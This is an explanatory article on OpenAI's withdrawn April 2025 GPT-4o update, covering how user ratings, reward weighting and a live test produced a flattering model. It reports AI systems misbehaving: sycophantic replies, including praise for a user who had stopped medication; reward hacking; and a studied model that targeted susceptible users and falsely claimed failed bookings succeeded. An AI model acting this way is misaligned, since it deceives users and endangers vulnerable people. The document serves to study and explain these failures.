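# Live user testing and the April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

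## The April 2025 update and the terms needed to follow it

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. In April 2025 about 500 million people used it each week, and its default language model was GPT-4o. Late that month OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, which it had first tested on a small number of users, who liked it. After the full release, the new version turned out to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, some of them dangerous, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The episode is of interest beyond OpenAI because live tests on users are standard practice in the software industry.

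### What users saw

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, tell of a user who asked, mockingly, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user asked whether he or she was one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. Going by the user's questions and thoughtfulness, ChatGPT answered, "you might actually be closer to that than you realize". (This exchange comes from a Wall Street Journal report of February 2026, which Mint reprinted.)

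Those two are funny, but a third case is serious. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) relays that a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." It is unclear whether the user was ill or testing the model, but the reply would be bad either way.

Exchanges like these became public because users posted them, and users post what is striking. The Journal's report in Mint notes that people on X and Reddit had begun to bait the chatbot into ridiculous answers. The examples therefore show what the updated model could produce, but not how often it responded this way to ordinary questions about, say, a tax form or a recipe.

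OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday 25 April. On Monday 28 April it started to return users to an earlier version, which took about a day. It published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's internal name for the April version was HH, and its name for the restored late March version was GG.

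### The terms

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interests. ChatGPT's verdict on the cereal cafe is an example. Praise alone does not make a reply sycophantic, since a good plan may deserve it. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. According to the passages that Georgetown Law reproduces, the facts in an answer should not change with the way a user phrases the question, and a user who wants a critique should get a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". HH therefore did not meet a standard that OpenAI had set before the release. OpenAI's description of the failure covers more than praise and includes validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The exchange about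 medication fits this wider description.

Post-training turns a base language model into an assistant. A base model has learned from a large amount of text how to continue any text it is given. Given a question about a headache, it might continue with more questions about headaches, whereas ChatGPT, which has been post-trained, answers the question. OpenAI describes two steps. Developers first train the model on example answers written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training process rates them, and the model changes slightly so that highly rated answers become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Each major update to GPT-4o after its launch in May 2024, including the April 2025 update, involved new post-training.

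A reward signal is a score for a model's answer during reinforcement learning. Developers combine several signals, giving each a weight. In the cereal cafe example, a signal for accuracy would score the reply that the cafe will probably fail higher, while a signal for users' approval might score a kinder reply higher. The weights determine which reply the training reinforces. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

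Before release, OpenAI checks a new version in several ways. One is offline evaluation, which tests a model on prepared prompts, without live users. For example, OpenAI can give the old and new GPT-4o the same set of math problems and count the right answers. Such a test costs little to run and is repeatable, but it can find only the kinds of faults that somebody thought to test for.

An A/B test is a live experiment that randomly gives some users a new version of a product and compares them with users of the current one. Each group is an arm of the test. When OpenAI tests a ChatGPT model this way, one arm uses the candidate model and another uses the current model. OpenAI compares the arms on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The assignment is random because, if users could choose their version, enthusiasts might all pick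 the new one, and a difference between the groups might come from the users rather than the model.

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product. The share of ChatGPT's users who return the next day is one. A thumbs-up is something else, because it records approval of a single answer and tells nothing about habit. (Thumbs come up twice in the history of HH: they fed a reward signal in training, and thumbs feedback is also among the measures OpenAI looks at in its A/B tests.)

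### Who is telling the story

Most of what outsiders know about the release comes from two posts by OpenAI. No one else could have described the training and review in such detail, but OpenAI was also the party at fault, and it wrote the posts in the days after the withdrawal, when journalists were already looking into the story. The first post says little about the cause except that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He liked the second far more and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service goes down.

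The comparison is fair up to a point. The second post deserves a good deal of trust on the order of events and on the admission that OpenAI launched the update although some of its expert testers had misgivings, since a company has little reason to make up facts that embarrass it. The post's explanation of the cause is weaker evidence, because OpenAI itself calls it an "early assessment" and outsiders have had no way to check it. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

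Hill and Valentino-DeVries's November 2025 New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, others anonymously because they feared for their jobs. The names HH and GG come from these interviews, as does the report that a handful of candidates went into the live test. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's posts mention only "usage patterns" and never state that return visits counted in HH's favor.

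The employees interviewed for the Times article spoke months after the event and may have had reasons to defend a decision or distance themselves from it. The article gives no figures from the test. The Times is also not a neutral party, since it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. Where they overlap, the interviews and the posts agree that the test users liked the update, the experts were uneasy, and OpenAI went ahead. This agreement is some evidence that the account is accurate, though it would be stronger evidence if none of the employees had spoken with the company's approval.

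The Wall Street Journal's February 2026 report is mainly about OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o and gives the April 2025 update only a few paragraphs. People involved in the training told the Journal, according to Mint's reprint, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o. This is evidence of how OpenAI trained the model over a long period, but it does not establish what was different in April. The Journal also reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, remained sycophantic. The article discloses that the Journal's owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI.

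Georgetown Law's brief, written by four former US government technologists, draws on public material, so it adds no inside evidence. It is useful for the exchanges it collects and its list of questions that OpenAI had left unanswered.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

To judge the live test, an outsider would need the following basic facts about it and the training that came before, but OpenAI's two posts leave them out.

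- The number of users in the test. OpenAI writes only of "a small number of our users". At 500 million users a week, one in a thousand makes 500,000 people and one in ten thousand makes 50,000, and either could pass for small.
- The length of the test. OpenAI concedes that it did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". This hints at a short test, or at least at measures of short-term reactions, but a weekend and a fortnight would both fit the description.
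- The values of the metrics. The test users "liked" the model. By how much, on which measures and with what margin of error, OpenAI does not reveal, nor whether HH did worse than the current version on anything.
- The weights on the reward signals. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its "primary reward signal", which had held sycophancy in check. It does not explain what that signal scored or how far its influence fell.

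The posts also omit smaller details, such as which version the comparison arm used. If it was GG, which seems likely from the dates, the test compared two sycophantic models, and even a perfect result would have shown only that users preferred HH to GG. Georgetown Law also asks what score an update had to reach before OpenAI would deploy it, and who authorized this one.

As of mid-October 2026, none of these figures appears to have come out since, in court or elsewhere. By February 2026 a California judge had consolidated 13 suits against OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing, and more followed. But on the April update, plaintiffs have relied on what the company had already published. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had skewed toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses, and Florida's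 suit, as PPC Land reports, quotes the same line. The Lines complaint also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a single week in the rush to first release GPT-4o, a year before the April 2025 update.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) goes further and alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to draw users into deeper conversations. In support, it cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" around ten times as often as "no". That figure describes ChatGPT's conversations in general and has no comparison group, and users may simply ask many questions whose answer is yes, so it cannot replace the missing results of the live test. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), eight more states sued on 14 October 2026, alleging that OpenAI had misled consumers about ChatGPT's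 safety, but these allegations are unproven.

The figures are perhaps more likely to come out through an investigation than a lawsuit. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Internal results from the April test seem to fall into both categories. The part of OpenAI's public response that Fortune (2026) quotes dealt with its protections for minors and people in difficult situations. Any records the company hands over will go to the investigators, who may or may not publish them.

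Even without the numbers, we can ask why a live test on real users came out positive for a model that OpenAI had to withdraw within days. The test may have been wrong because it had too few users or ran for too short a time, and a better one would have shown that people disliked HH. Or perhaps the test was right and most people in it did prefer HH, much as most people prefer a compliment to a correction, but the model had a problem that thumbs ratings and return visits do not record. A larger test would help in the first case, but in the second it would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same result.

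## How user ratings entered the model's training

If most people in the live test did prefer HH, one reason may be that earlier users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to shape it through one of its reward signals.

### From a thumb to a reward

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward answers that score well on a weighted mix of reward signals. OpenAI says that when it chooses these signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Over many prompts, small updates to the model add up to a general way of answering, which the model also applies to prompts that were not in its training.

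Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are hard to use directly in reinforcement learning because they apply to answers ChatGPT has already given, while training produces new answers that no user has seen. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model trained on past ratings to predict how people would rate any answer. OpenAI has not explained how it turned thumbs into scores, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with a similar signal. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples from its chatbot to predict whether a user would attach a heart emoji to a response.

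Such a score predicts approval by users who usually saw only one answer. A user who gave a thumbs-up to praise for the cafe had not read a candid reply and rejected it.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them into one model. HH included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information about the user from past conversations) and fresher data. The user feedback change introduced the thumbs signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI attributes the shift toward sycophancy to the changes' combined effect on the primary reward signal, and adds that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

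OpenAI calls its whole diagnosis early and hedges almost every step of it. It says each change "may have played a part". It is even more tentative about memory, which it has seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. It doesn't explain what the fresher data did. That much caution is reasonable four days after the start of a rollback. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to retrain HH without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and so on, and compare the results, but its posts report no such comparison.

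In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler account, OpenAI's teams reviewed what had gone into HH and found that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained models on thumbs ratings before this update. In its first post, OpenAI describes the ratings as a normal way of teaching its models to apply the Model Spec, but in its second it describes the thumbs signal as an addition in this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the ratings for a couple of years, had apparently not used them this way before. Perhaps it had used them differently, for instance to choose example answers. This matters for the diagnosis because GG, the March version, was sycophantic too. If OpenAI trained GG without the new signal, the signal may explain why HH was worse, but something else must explain GG's sycophancy.

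### How two harmless changes can tip the result

A toy example shows how OpenAI's version could work. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that there are only two signals, and that w is the weight on thumbs:

Total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

In a hypothetical example, the model writes two answers about the soggy cereal cafe, one candid and one flattering. The candid answer gets 1.0 from the primary signal and 0.2 from the thumbs signal, while the flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer totals 1 − 0.8w and the flattering answer totals 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36.

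Now suppose OpenAI improves the model's memory, so it can personalize its flattery by mentioning, for example, the bakery the user ran in college. Users like this even more, and the flattering answer's thumbs score rises from 0.9 to 1.0.

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Improved memory | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | yes | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 0.35 | no | 0.72 | 0.705 |
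| 0.35 | yes | 0.72 | 0.74 |

If a developer starts from the first row and tests either the memory change or the higher weight alone, candor wins. If he combines them, flattery wins. He could blame the weight, because the memory change doesn't alter the result at 0.1, or he could blame the combination, because candor wins at 0.35 without the memory change. The Times's and OpenAI's versions can therefore both be true of the same model.

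In the example, raising the weight to 0.35 did some harm even though the candid answer still won, because it cut that answer's lead from 0.29 to 0.015. The developer would have seen this if he had recorded the size of the lead as well as which answer won.

### What happened when Meta varied the weight

Meta ran a test close to this example on a real chatbot. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted heart reactions from users, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

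Users gave 9.7% more hearts when hearts had a weight of 0.1 than when they had no weight, and 28% more when the weight was 0.3. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores also fell. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Because users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, the version with the highest weight began to say goodbye even when users were not leaving. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the developers did not intend.

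The experiment is good evidence that giving extra weight to users' approval can lower scores on the other signals, even when that weight is fairly low. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, which Han and colleagues did not measure. Answers can be cheerful without flattering the user, and they can score lower on an automated helpfulness measure without giving bad advice. Unlike in the toy example, each signal in their experiment scored answers to its own set of prompts.

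### Whether people reward sycophancy

The toy example assumes that users prefer the flattering answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this assumption in the classic study *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. For each pair, a crowdworker had chosen the more helpful answer. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and then used statistics to estimate which features predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

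In a second experiment, crowdworkers saw a user's misconception and two replies, one that explained why it was wrong and one that agreed with it persuasively. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was hard to recognize. Anthropic trained its chatbot Claude 2 using a model that predicted human preferences. For the hardest misconceptions, that model scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

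Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But two forms decreased when the researchers had an earlier model write up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings cannot be the only source of its sycophancy.

A Meta study from October 2026 casts more doubt on the idea that raters simply like to hear that they are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is sycophantic only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. They used a language model to grade how far the answers in three datasets agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. In the Anthropic dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less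 agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

These averages are reassuring, but when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favor of the more agreeable answer. The gap was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, and Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena is the most similar to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because ordinary users judge answers in their own conversations. The datasets also differ in their questions and models, so we can't be sure that the raters account for the different results. Still, if ChatGPT's users resemble Chatbot Arena's, the thumbs signal was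 worst on the questions where flattery does the most damage.

Users may be worse judges than hired raters because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it, and the person most likely to hold the belief in a prompt is the one who wrote it. For this reason, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. They did not test the conjecture.

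### How training amplifies a small preference

A slight lean in the ratings can become a strong habit in the model. Shapira and colleagues start from a standard formula for the result of ideal training. The trained model gives an answer a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds between them by e raised to β times the difference in their rewards.

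Suppose we put the invented scores from the cafe example into this formula, with a model that flattered half the time before training and a β of 10. The trained model flatters about 5% of the time when w is 0.1 and 46% when w is 0.35, even though candor still has the higher reward. The memory change raises this only to 55%, so most of the increase comes from the weight, as in the Times's version. If β is 100, the model flatters 18% of the time when w is 0.35 and 88% once memory improves, so the large increase comes from combining the two changes, as in OpenAI's version. Which version is closer to the truth for HH therefore depends partly on how strongly OpenAI optimized for reward, which it has not disclosed.

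The paper's general result is that training makes a model agree more with false beliefs when agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards than correcting ones. When optimization is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer is enough to predict whether agreement will increase, but when it is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can decide the outcome. If the model almost always corrected the user before training, training has little agreement to amplify.

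To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers per prompt increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

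So the same reward model can reduce sycophancy on most questions and increase it on a large minority. These results come from public reward models tested on quiz questions, a setting not much like a request to ChatGPT for business advice. The percentages therefore should not be applied to HH, though the direction of the effect probably carries over.

Replacing human raters with an automated judge does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using another language model as the judge. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it.

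### Who gives the ratings

Most users never click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, reports ratings on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) over nine weeks. At Meta, users give a heart to about one message in a thousand. OpenAI's posts don't include ChatGPT's rate.

A small random sample can represent all users well, but ChatGPT's ratings come only from users who choose to give them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of users love flattery and rate 5% of the answers they get, while everyone else finds it mildly annoying and rates 0.5%. If all of them use ChatGPT equally, the flattery lovers supply 53% of the ratings. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favor flattery, even though nine in ten users dislike it. Heavy users would skew the ratings further because they see more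 answers they could rate. A developer can reduce the influence of frequent raters but can't recover the opinions of people who never rate.

Users also choose which answers to rate. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) readily chose the thumbs when an answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When an answer seemed potentially harmful, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. A reward signal built from thumbs would not include those complaints.

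*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. The study cannot establish that the users came to harm, but it suggests that people who are being led astray don't reliably notice and object. The ChatGPT user who claimed to have stopped taking medication, if really ill, may well have liked being told "I'm proud of you".

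### What a few susceptible users can do

Half a year before HH, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a model on user ratings could lead it to manipulate and deceive users. They had a small Llama model, which already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models, and these simulated users rated its answers. They trained it on the well-rated and badly rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process. The four settings were therapy-like talks, travel and other bookings, advice on risky actions, and political questions.

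Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because the simulated users rewarded it for supporting their wishes. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to use what it knew about each user to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the 2% and behaved well with everyone else, which maximized total reward. It scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding conventional safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, did not help much.

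The study's weakest point is that its ratings came from simulated users, not real people. The descriptions of the susceptible users also hinted that they were gullible, which made them easy to spot, although the researchers report that the result held up without these hints. The study therefore shows that such targeting can arise from ordinary training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. There is no public evidence that HH targeted anyone. It flattered people so indiscriminately that users complained right away. A model that flattered only the few users who rewarded it would be much harder to detect.

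### The role of memory

Memory gives a model the information it needs to treat users differently. Since 2025 researchers have tested how memory affects trained models, and their results are less favorable than OpenAI's cautious statement about it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a user profile directly before them. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average. Adding a conversation with a different person also raised it, but adding a long analytical text slightly lowered it, so the length of the added text alone did not cause the increase.

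*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history in five models and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts from old conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model built the profiles poorly.

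On the whole, this makes it more likely that memory contributed to HH's sycophancy. But the studies only test models that read about a user while answering him. They don't test whether memory makes flattery more personal during training, so that it gets higher ratings, as the toy example assumes.

### The case for using thumbs

OpenAI had good reasons to want this signal. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and often only the user knows what, such as code that didn't run or an answer that missed the question. Paid raters work from guidelines and may care about different things from the people who use the product, which is why Han and colleagues wanted to use hearts. They found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally went together. After the rollback, OpenAI planned to keep using user feedback but to change how it collects and uses it, giving heavy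 weight to long-term satisfaction.

A thumbs-down can mark a real fault and still reinforce the wrong behavior. In the booking setting of Williams and colleagues, the booking tool failed, and the simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the model told them so. The model could not repair the tool, but it could avoid mentioning the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

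Meta had a milder form of the problem, because users seldom give hearts to a refusal, even a proper one. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety signal to make up for this. That can work as long as the other signal has enough weight, a balance OpenAI believes it lost. Han and colleagues also suggest a more robust method, which they did not try, in which predicted hearts count only for answers that already score high on helpfulness. In the toy example, if thumbs count only when the primary score is at least 0.8, the flattering answer, at 0.6, gets nothing for its thumbs, and the candid answer wins at every weight, with or without memory. This works only if the primary signal gives flattering answers low scores.

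## The checks before release and the decision to launch

OpenAI had several chances to notice HH's flattery before the release. Its post of 2 May lists four kinds of checks it ran on new ChatGPT models at the time: offline evaluations, expert testing, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. Only the expert testers reported a problem with HH, and the company overruled them.

### From many candidates to one

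OpenAI updated GPT-4o routinely, and counted five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For the April update, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, its coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested these on some users. The version called HH stood out in that test.

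OpenAI describes a simpler process, in which it combines all the small changes into "a single updated model" and then evaluates that model for launch. Both descriptions can be true if each recipe produced its own combined model. A live test of one candidate shows OpenAI whether users prefer it to the current model. When several candidates are tested, OpenAI can also use the results to choose among them, and it will tend to choose the one that users like best.

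Suppose five candidate models are equally good at science and coding, equally safe, and differ only in how much they flatter, so they tie on the offline tests. If users tend to prefer flattery and the live test is large enough to detect this, the most flattering candidate wins, even if none of the five was trained on thumbs ratings. Choosing one model out of five has a much weaker effect than reinforcement learning, but with HH both would have favored flattery.

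### What each check looked for

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and it treated the scores as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. HH's results "generally looked good", even on the tests of behavior. A low score could evidently keep a model out of the handful of candidates, but OpenAI hasn't named a score that would have stopped an update or described what the personality tests rewarded. If they rewarded warmth, HH may have done well on them because it was sycophantic.

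The safety evaluations are the only checks that OpenAI calls blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release. They dealt mostly with malicious users who try to do direct harm with the model's help. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. It measured hallucinations (made-up facts) and deception too, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch. It tested its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, and had people attack them to find their weaknesses, which is called red teaming. OpenAI's post doesn't make clear whether HH went through these last two checks. Perhaps it did not, because the company expected a "fairly subtle" update.

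HH presumably passed the blocking tests. This is not very surprising, because the user who claimed to have stopped taking medication was not trying to misuse ChatGPT, and the reply "I'm proud of you" contains no dangerous information. The health tests come closer to this case, but OpenAI describes them as covering questions, and this user seems to have been making an announcement. OpenAI also focused on misuse when it monitored its live service. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

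OpenAI uses expert testing, which it calls a "vibe check", to catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to a new model at length and judge whether its answers feel helpful, respectful and in line with the Spec. The check worked for HH in that some testers told OpenAI the model's behavior felt slightly off. But these were opinions, and OpenAI concedes that it reviewed general behavior less formally than safety, so it could choose whether to act on them.

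OpenAI says it A/B tests a candidate model only after running the safety checks and concluding that the model is probably an improvement. It has not disclosed how bad a test result would have stopped HH from launching. HH's good result allowed it to proceed and was also OpenAI's reason for overruling the testers.

OpenAI may have released a slightly different version of the model from the one it tested in these checks. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote on X that the system message first released with the update had changed the model's behavior in unintended ways. A system message is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. If the test users had a different one, they tried a somewhat different product. OpenAI did not address this in its May post.

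### Why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy

None of the checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI knew it was a problem. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec "has an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic". He found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Fortune also quotes the Spec's warning that sycophancy "erodes trust". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* noted that OpenAI had already aimed to make future models less agreeable in the February 2025 edition. OpenAI published another edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) on 11 April, two weeks before HH launched.

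OpenAI's staff had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, about a month before HH came out, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few of his lieutenants to look into it.

Research on emotional reliance was further along. In the fall of 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That could mean heavy use harms people or that unhappy people use ChatGPT more, but either way it was a reason to monitor emotional reliance when releasing a new model.

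OpenAI says this research had not yet become part of its deployment process. The company had extensive tests for other parts of the Model Spec, such as privacy, disallowed content and whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. But it had no required test for the rule against sycophancy, so a candidate model could break that rule without failing a test.

OpenAI could have written such a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI did not have one. OpenAI was working on one in April 2025 and, after the rollback, decided to speed up that work. A crude version takes little effort. The tester describes the same business plan to the model twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and counts how often the user's own plan gets the better verdict. This would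 miss many kinds of sycophancy, but HH's was so blatant that the test might well have detected it. OpenAI would still have had to choose a pass mark, and requiring HH to be no worse than GG would have set a low bar because GG was sycophantic too.

Another reason OpenAI gives is that people had only recently begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in large numbers, and that this use "wasn't a primary focus". This fits its tests' emphasis on math, coding and malicious users, but it is less convincing as an excuse. In 2020, OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends that ran on the company's technology, and a debate about emotional manipulation followed. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". However, that debate concerned another company's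 app, and Krueger was speaking with hindsight.

### Two accounts of the decision

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with positive evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users. On the day of the release, Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". A week later, OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

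Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the same events from inside the company. In their account, the vibe check was the job of Model Behavior, a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and the team's objection was much more specific.

| Point | OpenAI, May 2025 | The Times, November 2025 | Who told the Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' reaction in the live test | They liked the model | They preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily | Four employees |
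| Who had doubts | Some expert testers | The Model Behavior team | One member of the team |
| What bothered them | A change in tone and style; behavior felt slightly off | Over-the-top validation and eagerness to keep the conversation going | No separate source given |
| Whether they named sycophancy | Not "explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing | The team created a Slack channel to discuss it | Three employees |
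| Order of the checks | Expert testing listed before the A/B test | Vibe check after the A/B test | No source given |
| Why HH won | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics beat the vibe check | No source given |

OpenAI admitted within days that good results with users had outweighed the doubts of experienced staff, so this claim does not depend on the word of unnamed employees. Neither account identifies the person who made the decision.

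The accounts differ most on what the experts objected to, and this affects how bad the decision looks. Tone can be a matter of taste, so a manager might reasonably weigh a complaint about it against the reactions of many users. But a model that flatters people breaks a rule in the company's own Model Spec. If the people who decided had heard that the model did this, they released HH knowing about the fault for which they later withdrew it.

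Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" might mean that nobody asked the testers to look for sycophancy, that none of them used the word in their feedback, or that they discussed it somewhere else, such as on Slack. The Times does not report that the people who made the decision had read the channel.

OpenAI and members of Model Behavior have opposite interests in how clear the warning was, since a vague one would reflect better on the company and a clear one on the team. The employees spoke to the Times after everyone knew what had been wrong with HH, so they could easily have remembered a vague unease as a diagnosis. But three people vouched for the creation of a Slack channel, which is a definite event and harder to misremember. It seems more likely than not that some staff had correctly identified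 the problem before the launch. It is unclear how far up the company their diagnosis went, though dated messages from the channel would probably settle that.

The order of the checks matters too. If the experts tried HH first, OpenAI gave ordinary users a model it had already been warned about. If they tried it last, as in the Times's account, they were objecting to a version that had just done better with users than its rivals, which made their case harder to argue. Perhaps they tried it at both stages.

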